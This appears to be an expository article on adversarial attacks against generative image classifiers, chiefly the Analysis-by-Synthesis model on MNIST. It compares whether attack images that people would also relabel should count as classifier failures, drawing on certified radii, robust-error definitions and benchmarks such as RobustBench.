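# When attacks on generative classifiers produce images that people would also relabel

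## How a generative classifier decides and what an attack on it is

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The usual kind is discriminative, which means it learns a direct mapping from images to labels. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class under which the given image is most probable. Someone can attack either kind by deliberately altering a picture until the label changes. The altered picture usually looks just like the original to people when the target is discriminative, but often looks different when the target is generative. Researchers disagree about how to count the cases where it looks different.

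An attacker might start with a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits used in much of this research, then fade the stroke at the upper right and darken a few pixels at the upper left until a generative classifier returns 5. People who see the altered image may hesitate, or may also call it a 5. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an MNIST 3 that turns into a 5 when only 20 of its 784 pixels change. The models in that example still returned 3, because training had made them so resistant to small changes.

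### Bayes' rule and the ABS model

Write x for the image and y for the label. A generative classifier applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The left side is the probability of the label given the image, which a classifier has to supply. The class-conditional likelihood p(x|y) is the probability the model gives to the image if it belongs to class y, and p(y) is how common the class is, estimated from the training data. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so it cannot change their order, and the rule shortens to p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y). The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so the decision only requires comparing ten likelihoods. If p(x|3) is nine times p(x|5) and the other digits have negligible likelihoods, the classifier returns 3 with a probability of about 0.9.

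A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly, without the harder task of estimating p(x|y). *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) notes that the distribution of images within a class may contain a lot of structure that has little effect on which label is right. Slant and stroke width in a handwritten digit are examples.

The harder task has a benefit, which Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) illustrate with cats and dogs in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* A generative classifier's score for each class is a log-probability, log p(x, y), so it has a definite meaning even without comparison to the other scores. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat is classified as "dog". Under a perfect generative model, either the picture is ambiguous or its score as a dog is far below that of normal dog pictures. Much of the case for generative classifiers rests on this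 reasoning, which depends heavily on the model being perfect. A real model only approximates the distribution of dog pictures, and an attacker can look for places where the approximation is bad.

Bayes' rule only compares classes with each other, so the classifier can be nearly certain of a class even when the image resembles none of them. If a patch of noise has a log-likelihood of −1000 under class 3 and −1010 under every other class, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely under class 3 than under any other. The classifier therefore labels it a 3 with near certainty.

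The debate centres on the Analysis-by-Synthesis model (ABS), a generative classifier that Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. ABS consists of ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code of eight numbers and a decoder that turns such a code back into an image. Each autoencoder trains only on images of its own digit, so the decoder for 5 has learned to produce only fives.

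To classify a picture, ABS searches each autoencoder for the code whose drawing best matches it. The search tries 8,000 random codes, keeps the best one and refines it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Schott and colleagues leave the encoder out at this stage, because it is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool. Up to a constant, the resulting score for class y is

ℓ(x, y) = max over z of [ −‖G(z, y) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ]

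where G(z, y) is the drawing that the decoder for y makes from the code z, σ is a fixed width, and the penalty grows as the code moves away from the typical ones. A class scores well if its decoder can draw something close to the picture without resorting to a strange code. The score stands in for a lower bound on log p(x|y), since the exact likelihood would require a sum over all possible codes. The class with the highest bound wins.

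Schott and colleagues deal with the noise problem by adding a small constant to every class's likelihood before normalising. When all ten likelihoods are tiny compared with that constant, each digit gets a probability near one tenth, much as a person would report no preference. ABS classifies 99.0% of unaltered test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary convolutional network in the same comparison. A variant, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white.

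Generative classifiers newer than ABS use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists several that turn off-the-shelf diffusion models into Bayesian classifiers. These classifiers estimate p(x|y) differently from ABS but choose a label by the same rule.

### Distances, budgets and the minimal attack image

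*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the common definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x and a wrong label t, a targeted adversarial example is an image x′ close to x that the classifier labels t. In the untargeted form, the classifier can give x′ any wrong label.

Three measures of how close two images are to each other are widely used. All three compare the images pixel by pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The table gives all three measures for two invented alterations of an MNIST digit. One switches 20 pixels from black to white or from white to black, and the other shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1.

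| Distance | What it measures | 20 pixels switched fully | All 784 pixels shifted by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels that differ | 20 | 784 |
| L2 | Square root of the summed squared differences | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| L∞ | Largest difference in any single pixel | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The first alteration is much smaller than the second under L0 but larger under L2 and L∞. The second would look like a slight greying of the whole image, while the first could turn the digit into a different one. Carlini and Wagner warn that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with photographs, in which a change with an L2 size of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird in the picture.

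The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance an attacker may move an image. Schott and colleagues report results on MNIST for budgets of 12 in L0, 1.5 in L2 and 0.3 in L∞. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under every change of size at most ε. It recommends plotting robust accuracy over the whole range of ε, because the ranking of two classifiers can change as the budget grows.

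Attacks fall into two families that produce different images. *AttackBench* (2024) describes fixed-budget attacks as making the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong class, within a set limit on the size of the change, and minimum-norm attacks as searching for the closest image that changes the label. The result of a minimum-norm attack is the minimal attack image, x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the smallest change that makes the classifier return a different label.

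The smallest change that fools a classifier is hard to find, and any attack may miss it, so each attack gives only an upper bound. Madry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images and reported that half of the test digits needed an L2 change of more than 5 to fool it. Schott and colleagues attacked the same defence with a method that uses only the classifier's final answers, and found a median of only 1.4. A large change that looks meaningful may therefore only mean that the attack was weak. The usual remedy is to run many attacks and keep the smallest change found for each image.

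A minimal attack image lies on the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, and it does so by construction. Suppose that it lay some way inside the region where the classifier returns 5. Then one could move it a little back towards the original 3, the classifier would still return 5, and the distance would be shorter, so the image was not minimal after all. The search procedures follow the same logic. Some attacks start from the clean image and push until the label changes. Others, which *BlackboxBench* (2023) calls decision-based, start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and close in on the clean one. (The argument holds for L2 and L∞. Under L0 a pixel counts in full however little it changes, so a minimal image is one in which restoring any altered pixel brings the old label back, and it can sit slightly past the boundary.)

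At the boundary between 3 and 5, ABS gives the two classes equal scores. If the penalties for the two codes are also about the same, the image is about as far from the best 3 the model can generate as from the best 5. Such an image should look like something between the two digits if the generated images look like digits to people and L2 distance is a fair guide to what people see, but neither condition is certain to hold.

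Latent Descent, an attack by Schott and colleagues, uses this structure. It finds the most likely wrong class, moves the image 1% of the way towards the model's best drawing for that class, and repeats until the label changes. A binary search between the result and the original then makes the change as small as possible. Because the attack mixes in a drawing of another digit, its output would tend to look like a blend of two digits even if a smaller, meaningless change could also fool the model. This is one reason it matters that they also ran attacks of quite different kinds.

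The boundary argument applies to every classifier with smoothly varying scores, including those whose minimal attack images look to anyone like unaltered threes. We therefore can't infer how people would label an image from its being on the model's boundary. Schott and colleagues make the more specific claim that the ABS boundary is close to where people's own labels change.

### Ambiguous images and images that have changed class

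Researchers call attack images of this sort "semantically meaningful", but they use the phrase in two senses. Schott and colleagues mean images that "start looking like samples that could belong to either class", such as a digit that a person could read as either a 3 or a 5. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) uses the phrase in a stronger sense. Its procedure adds "semantically meaningful features" of a chosen class to a starting image, aiming for an image that has plainly changed to that class.

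Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, note that when the perturbation budget is large or unlimited, people and the attacked model may agree about the altered image. The image is then a valid example of another class, and in their view the attack has not succeeded. They also found that some of the images they had synthesised to make two models disagree were ambiguous to people, a different outcome that a single label is too coarse to measure. Their observers rated the probability of each digit separately, from 0% to 100%, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100%. An observer could rate both 3 and 5 as likely, or rate every digit at zero for a picture that showed none.

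How researchers collect labels can determine which kind of image they find. Tramèr and colleagues count an image as changed only if more than 70% of their labellers agree on a new label. If half the labellers choose 3 and half choose 5, the image does not count as changed, even though it fits the definition of Schott and colleagues about as well as an image can.

If a classifier drew the boundary between 3 and 5 where people do, a minimal attack that changes a 3 until the classifier labels it 5 would always produce an ambiguous image. The classifier switched too early if everyone still calls the image a 3, and too late if everyone calls it a 5. Switching too late is also a disagreement with people, though it is easy to mistake for success because the altered image looks convincing. A clear 5 from a fixed-budget attack doesn't show that the classifier switched too late, because the attacker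 may have pushed the image well past the point where the label first changed.

The attacks described here target generative classifiers. A different kind of attack uses a generative model to fool an ordinary classifier. For example, *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) gives a method for synthesising images that keep the meaning of one class while the classifier assigns them to another.

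With these terms defined, three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether a classifier has failed when people also find the attack image ambiguous or would relabel it. The second is how to score a classifier's agreement with people who sometimes disagree with each other. The third is how far a labelling study can settle the first two.

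## The view that the classifier has not failed

On one view, a classifier that switches from 3 to 5 has made no mistake if people would also hesitate over the altered image. Any classifier with more than one possible answer has a decision boundary, and an attacker who may change an image without limit can always cross it, if necessary by replacing the 3 with a real 5. A person would change their answer for that image too. On this view, a changed label therefore counts against the classifier only when the image still looks like a 3.

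Schott and colleagues argue along these lines in an earlier version of the ABS paper. They were worried because almost every image has close neighbours that an ordinary network labels differently, which as far as they knew is not true of people. They think a robust classifier should keep the same label when the altered image looks much the same to a person. They regard L2, L∞ and L0 as poor measures of how similar two images look, but expect a classifier that is robust in this perceptual sense to do well on them too.

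Schott and colleagues turned the idea into a test, under which MNIST is solved only when a model labels at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly and its adversarial examples are semantically meaningful, that is, ambiguous between two classes. The test has no perturbation budget, which avoids a problem they found when they compared Binary ABS with a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the Madry network kept 88% accuracy and Binary ABS kept 77%. But Madry and colleagues had optimised their network for exactly that budget, and at 0.35 Binary ABS would have been well ahead.

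Golan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the definition of an adversarial example. They define it as an image on which a model disagrees with an oracle, the source of the true label, which in image recognition is usually human judgement. Asking people about every candidate image during an attack would be slow and expensive, so attackers normally assume that the true label stays the same within the perturbation budget. Golan and colleagues point out that this assumption is only certain to hold for changes too small to matter. When it fails, the classifier should not be judged against the original label.

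Some attack designers treat resemblance to the target class as a defect. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) draws attack images from the product of two distributions. One gives high probability to images that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class, and the other to images that keep the content of the original. If the classifier has learned what the target class looks like, the samples show traces of both classes. The paper aims to choose the two distributions so that this overlap is as small as possible. An attacker with that aim wants the classifier to label an image 5 when people see no 5 in it, which would never happen with a classifier that responded only to what people see in a 5.

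On this view, a classifier still fails if it returns 5 for an image that people plainly see as a 3, or if it confidently labels an image that people cannot recognise. Schott and colleagues claim that ABS mostly avoids both failures, and the form of its score gives some reason to expect this.

### Why the cheapest attack draws part of the other digit

For unaltered images, the ABS score depends far more on the squared distance between the image and a class's best drawing than on the penalty for unusual codes. The distance term comes from assuming that every image is a clean drawing plus a random error in each pixel, and that the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same width σ everywhere. The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the square of the error, so adding up the pixels gives the squared distance.

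Suppose for simplicity that each class has a single fixed drawing, m₃ for the 3 and m₅ for the 5, and ignore the penalties. The 3 wins as long as the squared distance to m₅ is larger than the squared distance to m₃. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image x, the difference between the two becomes

‖x + δ − m₅‖² − ‖x + δ − m₃‖² = ‖x − m₅‖² − ‖x − m₃‖² − 2 δ·(m₅ − m₃)

where the dot means multiplying the two patterns pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The size of δ has dropped out, because any change adds the same ‖δ‖² to both squared distances. A speckle pattern that has nothing to do with the difference between the digits therefore leaves the answer as it was. Only the part of δ that lies along m₅ − m₃ has any effect.

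That difference is itself an image, positive where the 5 has ink and the 3 has none, and negative where the 3 has ink and the 5 has none. The most efficient attack for a given L2 size adds some of the missing ink and erases some of the extra ink, so the altered image looks partly like a 5. In an ordinary network, the direction in which the label is most sensitive is learned in training and need not resemble a digit.

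The real ABS model searches for the code that best fits each image, so its drawings are not fixed. If the attacker thickens a stroke, the decoder for 3 may be able to draw a thicker 3 too, so the attacker has to get away from every 3 that the decoder can produce. The same flexibility can also help the attacker. If the decoder for 5 can produce an odd 5 that is almost a 3, the minimal attack image would lie between a 3 and something very like a 3, and people would see no 5 in it. The penalty on unusual codes discourages this, and a code of only eight numbers probably does too, but neither rules it out. The argument therefore holds only as far as each decoder is limited to drawings that people would accept as its digit.

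### A radius within which the answer cannot change

Schott and colleagues use the same geometry to calculate, for each image, a distance within which no attack can succeed. Let a be the distance from the image to the drawing that ABS chose for the true class y, and let d_c be the distance from the image to the nearest drawing of another class c. The attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of ε.

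After the change, the true class can always fall back on its old drawing, which is now at most a + ε away. Its score therefore satisfies

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≥ −(a + ε)² / 2σ² − P_y

where P_y is the penalty for the old code. No drawing of class c can be closer than d_c − ε, and no code can have a penalty below some minimum P₀. So, for ε up to d_c,

ℓ(x + δ, c) ≤ −(d_c − ε)² / 2σ² − P₀

Class c cannot win while the lower bound on y's score is above the upper bound on its own. The radius is the value of ε at which the two bounds meet. Setting them equal and factorising the difference of squares gives

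(d_c − a − 2ε)(d_c + a) = 2σ²(P_y − P₀)

and therefore

ε = (d_c − a)/2 − σ²(P_y − P₀)/(d_c + a)

The last term corrects for the penalties. Without it, the guaranteed radius is (d_c − a)/2. For example, an image that is 1 unit from the best 3 and 5 units from the best 5 cannot be classified as a 5 after any change smaller than 2 units. Each unit of change moves the image at most one unit closer to the 5 and one unit further from the 3, so it shrinks the gap of 4 by at most 2. The radius for an image is the smallest such value over the nine wrong digits.

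The calculation is conservative. The worst case requires a change that moves the image directly away from one drawing and towards the other, which is possible only if the image lies on the line between them. The calculation also ignores any new drawing that the decoder for the true class might produce. It could be too optimistic, because it would overstate d_c if the search missed the nearest drawing of a wrong class. Schott and colleagues consider this unlikely, since they search a smooth space of only eight dimensions and start from thousands of random codes.

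Averaged over the MNIST test images, the guaranteed radius is 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. The best earlier figure that Schott and colleagues cite for a model with 99% accuracy is 0.48. A change of size 0.69 spread evenly over 784 pixels shifts each pixel by about 0.025, so for a typical digit the guarantee rules out an attack that changes every pixel very faintly. Schott and colleagues' attacks needed a median change of 2.3. The guarantee does not cover changes between 0.69 and 2.3, and only inspecting the images can show whether a successful attack of that size would be meaningful to people.

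### The same rule with a different noise assumption

Schott and colleagues attribute the smoothness of the scores to their choice of a Gaussian. The derivation also requires the Gaussian to have the same width for every pixel, and an invented four-pixel example shows how much the smoothness depends on that.

Class A has the average image (1, 1, 0, 0) and class B has (0, 1, 1, 0.01). The attacker starts from the class A average, x = (1, 1, 0, 0). People who compared the two classes would notice that the first pixel is white in A and the third is white in B, but not that the fourth is very slightly lighter in B. Two classifiers use these averages, assume Gaussian noise, and apply Bayes' rule with equally common classes. They differ only in the standard deviation they assume for the fourth pixel.

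| | All four standard deviations equal to 1 | Fourth pixel 0.01, the others 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of A over B in log-likelihood, at x | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Smallest L2 change that reaches a tie | 0.71 | 0.015 |
| Image at the tie | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.005) | (0.99985, 1, 0.00015, 0.015) |
| Appearance | Halfway between A and B | The same as A |

The two averages are √2.0001, or about 1.41, apart, and with equal standard deviations the tie lies halfway between them. This agrees with the formula (d_c − a)/2, since a is zero here. The attack moves half of the white from the first pixel to the third, so it draws half of the other class's pattern.

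In the second classifier, an error of 0.01 in the fourth pixel counts as much as an error of 1 in any other pixel. The first and third pixels together favour A by 1.0, and the attacker can leave them almost unchanged. Raising the fourth pixel to 0.015 puts it 1.5 standard deviations from A's average but only 0.5 from B's. That favours B by (1.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 1.0, so the two classes tie. This change is about 47 times smaller than the one the first classifier requires, and nobody would see it. The second classifier was also more confident than the first on the unaltered image.

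Both classifiers are generative, so the meaningful attack images come as much from the noise assumption as from the generative approach. The easily fooled classifier may be the better model of the images. If the fourth pixel stays within about 0.01 of its average, the narrow width raises the average log-likelihood by about 4.1 per image, so maximum-likelihood training would lead to it. In MNIST, the pixels near the border are black in almost every image, so training would tend to make the widths there very narrow if they were learned for each pixel.

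The published descriptions of ABS differ on this point. In the earlier version of the paper, Schott and colleagues write that neural networks set both the average and the standard deviation of each distribution. The final version mentions only the averages, and its bounds use a single σ. Both versions report the same accuracy and median attack distances for ABS, which suggests that Schott and colleagues corrected the description rather than the model. Anyone who rebuilt ABS from the earlier description might still get a classifier closer to the fragile one in the example.

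Experiments on trained models also show that being generative is not enough to make a classifier robust. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) built MNIST classifiers from a flow model, which computes an image's exact likelihood by passing it through a chain of reversible steps. The two most accurate versions labelled 99.0% and 99.3% of unaltered digits correctly, about as many as ABS. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fooled both on every image within a budget of 1.5, at which ABS kept 80% accuracy. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in more than their noise assumptions and the two teams ran different attacks. Still, the flow models used the same Bayes' rule as ABS and had none of its apparent robustness.

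The likelihood did help detect some attacks. A simple likelihood threshold would have rejected almost all the images from the Carlini and Wagner attack as unlike any digit. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels, was harder to detect. Between 36% and 43% of its attempts caused a misclassification and passed the threshold.

Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even a nearly perfect generative model can fail badly as a classifier. In their construction, almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball, and a small share lies inside the ball. Almost all of class 1 lies much further out, with a far smaller share inside the ball. A point inside the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0. Suppose a model is exactly right about class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume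 lies close to its surface, so this model is almost exactly right about class 0 as well. Inside the ball, however, it gives class 0 even less probability than the tiny share of class 1, so it classifies points there as class 1.

An attacker can take almost any point of class 0 and push it slightly inwards. The model then confidently returns the wrong class and the likelihood rises, although the true class has not changed. Nearly half of the data is open to this attack. The result does not contradict the radius that Schott and colleagues calculate, which depends on the measured distances for a particular image and shrinks to zero where a wrong class fits the image equally well. But it does mean that nobody can infer that attack images will be meaningful just because the generative model is good.

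The Gaussian assumption is not enough by itself either. Li and colleagues trained several classifiers that all modelled pixels with a squared-error loss, which is equivalent to assuming equal Gaussian widths. One of them used a separate network to predict the label from the image and its code. A simple one-step attack fooled it at an L∞ budget of 0.2, where an attacked image of a 7 still looked much like the original. The protection seems to require that the label come from comparing the likelihoods.

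### What attacks on ABS produced

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each of their MNIST classifiers and kept the smallest successful change for each test image. The table gives their L2 results. The plain network is a convolutional network with no defence. The table leaves out an ordinary network with rounded pixels, which did slightly worse than the plain one.

| Classifier | Unaltered digits correct | Median L2 attack distance | Accuracy at a budget of 1.5 | How Schott and colleagues describe its attack images |
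|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 8% | Changes almost invisible |
| Network of Madry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 | 35% | Changes clearly visible but make little sense |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 53% | Some lie between two digits |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 | 39% | Changes clearly visible and often meaningful |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 80% | Changes clearly visible and often meaningful |

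An attack on ABS has to change an image about twice as much as an attack on the plain network does. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the most similar training image, fits the geometric explanation because it also compares squared distances. The closest image that changes its answer should therefore tend to lie between two real digits. It fails the test that Schott and colleagues set because its accuracy on unaltered digits is low.

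Binary ABS can be fooled by a slightly smaller L2 change than the network of Madry and colleagues, yet Schott and colleagues found its attack images more meaningful. Binary ABS rounds each pixel to black or white, so an attacker can redraw a digit in grey just past the halfway point, which takes a much smaller L2 change than redrawing it in white. The two models have about the same median distance, so median distance alone doesn't show the difference in how meaningful their attack images are.

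The results under other distances also fit the mechanism. The median L0 attack changed 22 pixels on ABS and 36 on Binary ABS, compared with 9 on the plain network and 4 on the network of Madry and colleagues. ABS was much weaker under L∞, with a median attack size of 0.23 and only 8% accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Its score depends on squared L2 distance, and a change of 0.3 in each of 784 pixels has an L2 size of 8.4, several times the size an attack on ABS needs. If agreement with people is what matters, the 8% accuracy is not a failure as long as the altered images look ambiguous. The side-by-side images in the main text don't show whether they do, because they come only from L2 attacks.

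Schott and colleagues picked one test digit at random from each of the ten classes and showed the smallest successful change for every classifier. An appendix adds digits drawn at random from four bands of attack size, from the easiest to fool to the hardest. Random selection protects against cherry-picked examples. At a budget of 1.5, the Boundary Attack, which does not use the model's drawings, was more effective against ABS than Latent Descent, whose blending favours in-between digits. Used alone, the Boundary Attack left 83% accuracy and Latent Descent left 85%.

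Schott and colleagues judged for themselves that the images are meaningful, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports an experiment in which other people labelled them. They make this claim about "most" adversarial examples in the abstract, "many" in the list of contributions and the attack images in general in the results. A test that requires a model's adversarial examples to be meaningful needs the actual share that are, which the paper does not give. Schott and colleagues conclude that MNIST is still not solved and claim only that their approach has great potential.

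Earlier readings of this kind have proved unreliable. Madry and colleagues showed L2 attack images for their network and suggested that the images were beginning to make sense to people. In an earlier version of their paper, Schott and colleagues report that they found much smaller changes for the same network, and that these were also much less meaningful. A stronger attack on ABS could in principle also find smaller, less meaningful changes.

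Li and colleagues provide some independent support. Their generative classifiers also used autoencoders and a squared-error loss, but estimated the likelihoods by sampling a few codes instead of searching for the best one. When they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST, they attributed its successes mainly to ambiguous digits on the boundary between the original class and the new one as people see them. They themselves marked which digits in their printed examples were ambiguous, so this interpretation also comes from the people who built the model.

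They also tried to detect attacks by comparing the classifier's probabilities with those it normally gives for the class it has chosen. This caught more than 95% of the images from the same attack, because the attack stops when two classes are nearly tied. A near tie is a reasonable response to a digit that could be a 3 or a 5, and a classifier that could report the tie would not have to choose either label. But the detection worked equally well on the discriminative classifiers, and a near tie is still a mistake on an image that everyone sees as a 3. The split probabilities therefore support the view only if people also disagree about the label.

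### Images that resemble no digit

Random noise has no original label, so a classifier's answer can only be judged against what people see, and they see no digit. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of one chosen digit until it reached 90%. The plain network and the network of Madry and colleagues both gave confident answers to images that people could not recognise. ABS gave no confident answers to such images.

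The small constant that ABS adds to every likelihood explains much of the difference. If the constant is η, the favoured digit has likelihood L, and the other nine likelihoods are negligible, then the probability of the favoured digit is (L + η)/(L + 10η), which reaches 0.9 only when L is 80 times η. An image gets a likelihood that high only if it is close to something the digit's decoder can generate. Schott and colleagues also added a constant to ordinary networks, adjusted for each network, and found no improvement on unrecognisable images. An ordinary network's scores do not measure closeness to anything, and can be very large for an image far from all the training data.

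The constant may also have made the search harder, because a search that follows small improvements has little to guide it when all ten probabilities are nearly equal. Golan and colleagues ran a separate search that also started from noise but turned scores into probabilities differently. It did find images that ABS confidently classified as one digit and a discriminative network classified as another. People could almost always recognise the digit that ABS assigned.

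Golan and colleagues tested whether discriminative networks fail on such images only because they have never seen anything but digits. They trained one of their networks on a wide range of non-digit images as well, and it still detected digits in pictures that meant nothing to people.

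## The view that any changed answer within the allowed perturbation is a failure

The usual measure of robustness doesn't depend on how the altered image looks. Researchers fix a perturbation budget before the attack, keep the original label as the right answer, and count any other answer as an error. If an attack within the budget alters a 3 and the classifier calls it a 5, that counts as the same error whether the image still looks like a 3 or now looks convincingly like a 5.

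### Robust error

Tramèr and colleagues write this score, the robust error, as

L_ε(f) = E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

Here f is the classifier, x an image from the dataset, y its original label, and Δ a change no larger than the budget ε. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the classifier's answer differs from y and 0 if it matches. The maximum is therefore 1 if any allowed change produces an answer other than y, and E averages this maximum over the dataset. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. The formula contains no label for the altered image x + Δ. The attacks of Schott and colleagues left ABS with 80% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, so its robust error at that budget is at least 20%, regardless of how many of the altered digits looked like something else.

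*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early argument for such a budget. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its answer over a difference the camera would not have recorded. But for MNIST the same paper used an L∞ budget of 0.25, about 64 times as large. It justified this by what people see rather than what the equipment records, arguing that MNIST pixels roughly encode "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read digits altered by that much.

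The formula can also serve as a training target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues replace the count of errors with a smooth loss L, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. They then look for the network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is an attack. Their method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone over the budget, and repeats. The outer minimum then adjusts the network so that it returns y for the attacked images as well. Madry and colleagues call the whole procedure adversarial training.

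To check that the attack was finding changes close to the worst possible, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that a network trained against this attack would also resist any other attack that relies on gradients. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy, and their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%.

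If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed attack can fool the network, even one that nobody has invented yet. A guarantee that all successful attacks will look meaningful to people is much harder to state precisely, and harder still to train for.

### A score that anyone can check

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced a public leaderboard for robust accuracy. They set one maximum perturbation for each dataset and distance. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255 under L∞, about 3% of the brightness range, or 0.5 under L2. For ImageNet's larger photographs it is 4/255 under L∞. They test every entry themselves with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. AutoAttack has no settings to tune for a particular model. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard reports the lowest accuracy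 found under any attack. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in the paper labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.56% under attack.

These conventions are still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) attacks its models with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and reports results on AutoAttack, which it describes as the most trusted test.

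Part of the appeal is that other people can refute a claim stated in these terms. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, meaning stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives 90% accuracy within an L∞ budget of 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the model, as an example of a complete claim. Anyone who lowers the accuracy to 85% within that budget has refuted the claim, without needing a panel to judge the images.

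This matters because claims of robustness have often been wrong. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. If the designers of those defences had been free to decide afterwards which attack images were reasonable mistakes, many of the refutations would have become disputes over which images counted. This can easily happen, as shown by the suggestion that the Madry network's attack images were beginning to make sense to people, which a stronger attack later undermined. *Position* (2025) makes a related complaint about attacks on large language models, arguing that researchers there now work on problems that are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate, although even the simple problem of small bounded changes to images remains largely unsolved.

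RobustBench has strict entry rules to keep its comparisons reliable. It excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each input, because standard attacks work badly on them and can make them look stronger than they are. This rule would exclude ABS, which searches for the best codes for each input. Binary ABS would also break the rule against models with zero gradients, because it rounds its inputs. The leaderboard therefore can't compare ABS with the networks it was meant to improve on, and the evidence for the claims about ABS comes from attacks that its designers adapted to it.

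### Three definitions applied to one image

The formula reflects a choice about what to compare the classifier's answer with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) separates three definitions that papers had used without always distinguishing them. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer for image x and c(x) the true label, which for pictures of digits is usually the label people would give. The attacker changes x into a nearby image x′.

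Suppose x is an image of a 3 that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker then changes enough pixels, within the budget, that everyone reads the new image x′ as a 5, and the classifier also returns 5.

| Definition | The classifier fails if | The 3 that became a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 5 ≠ 3, so a failure |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 5 ≠ 3, so a failure |
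| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 5 = 5, so no failure |

The robust-error formula uses the corrupted-instance definition, because y is the true label of the original image. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter definition, under which an answer is a failure only if it differs from both c(x) and c(x′). The classifier's answer here would not be a failure under that definition either.

The definitions differ in how much human work they need. Prediction change requires no true labels, and the corrupted-instance definition requires only the labels that come with the dataset. The error-region definition requires a new label for every altered image, and some images may not have one. If half of the people asked read x′ as a 3 and half as a 5, c(x′) has no single value, and the error-region definition cannot be applied until someone decides how to handle the split. Much of the appeal of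 using the original label is that it always exists.

Diochnos and colleagues nevertheless recommend the error-region definition, because only that definition guarantees that the classifier mislabels the perturbed image when an attack succeeds. A classifier that always gives the true label has zero adversarial risk under this definition. Its risk can be high under the other two, because the attacker only has to find a nearby image whose true label is different.

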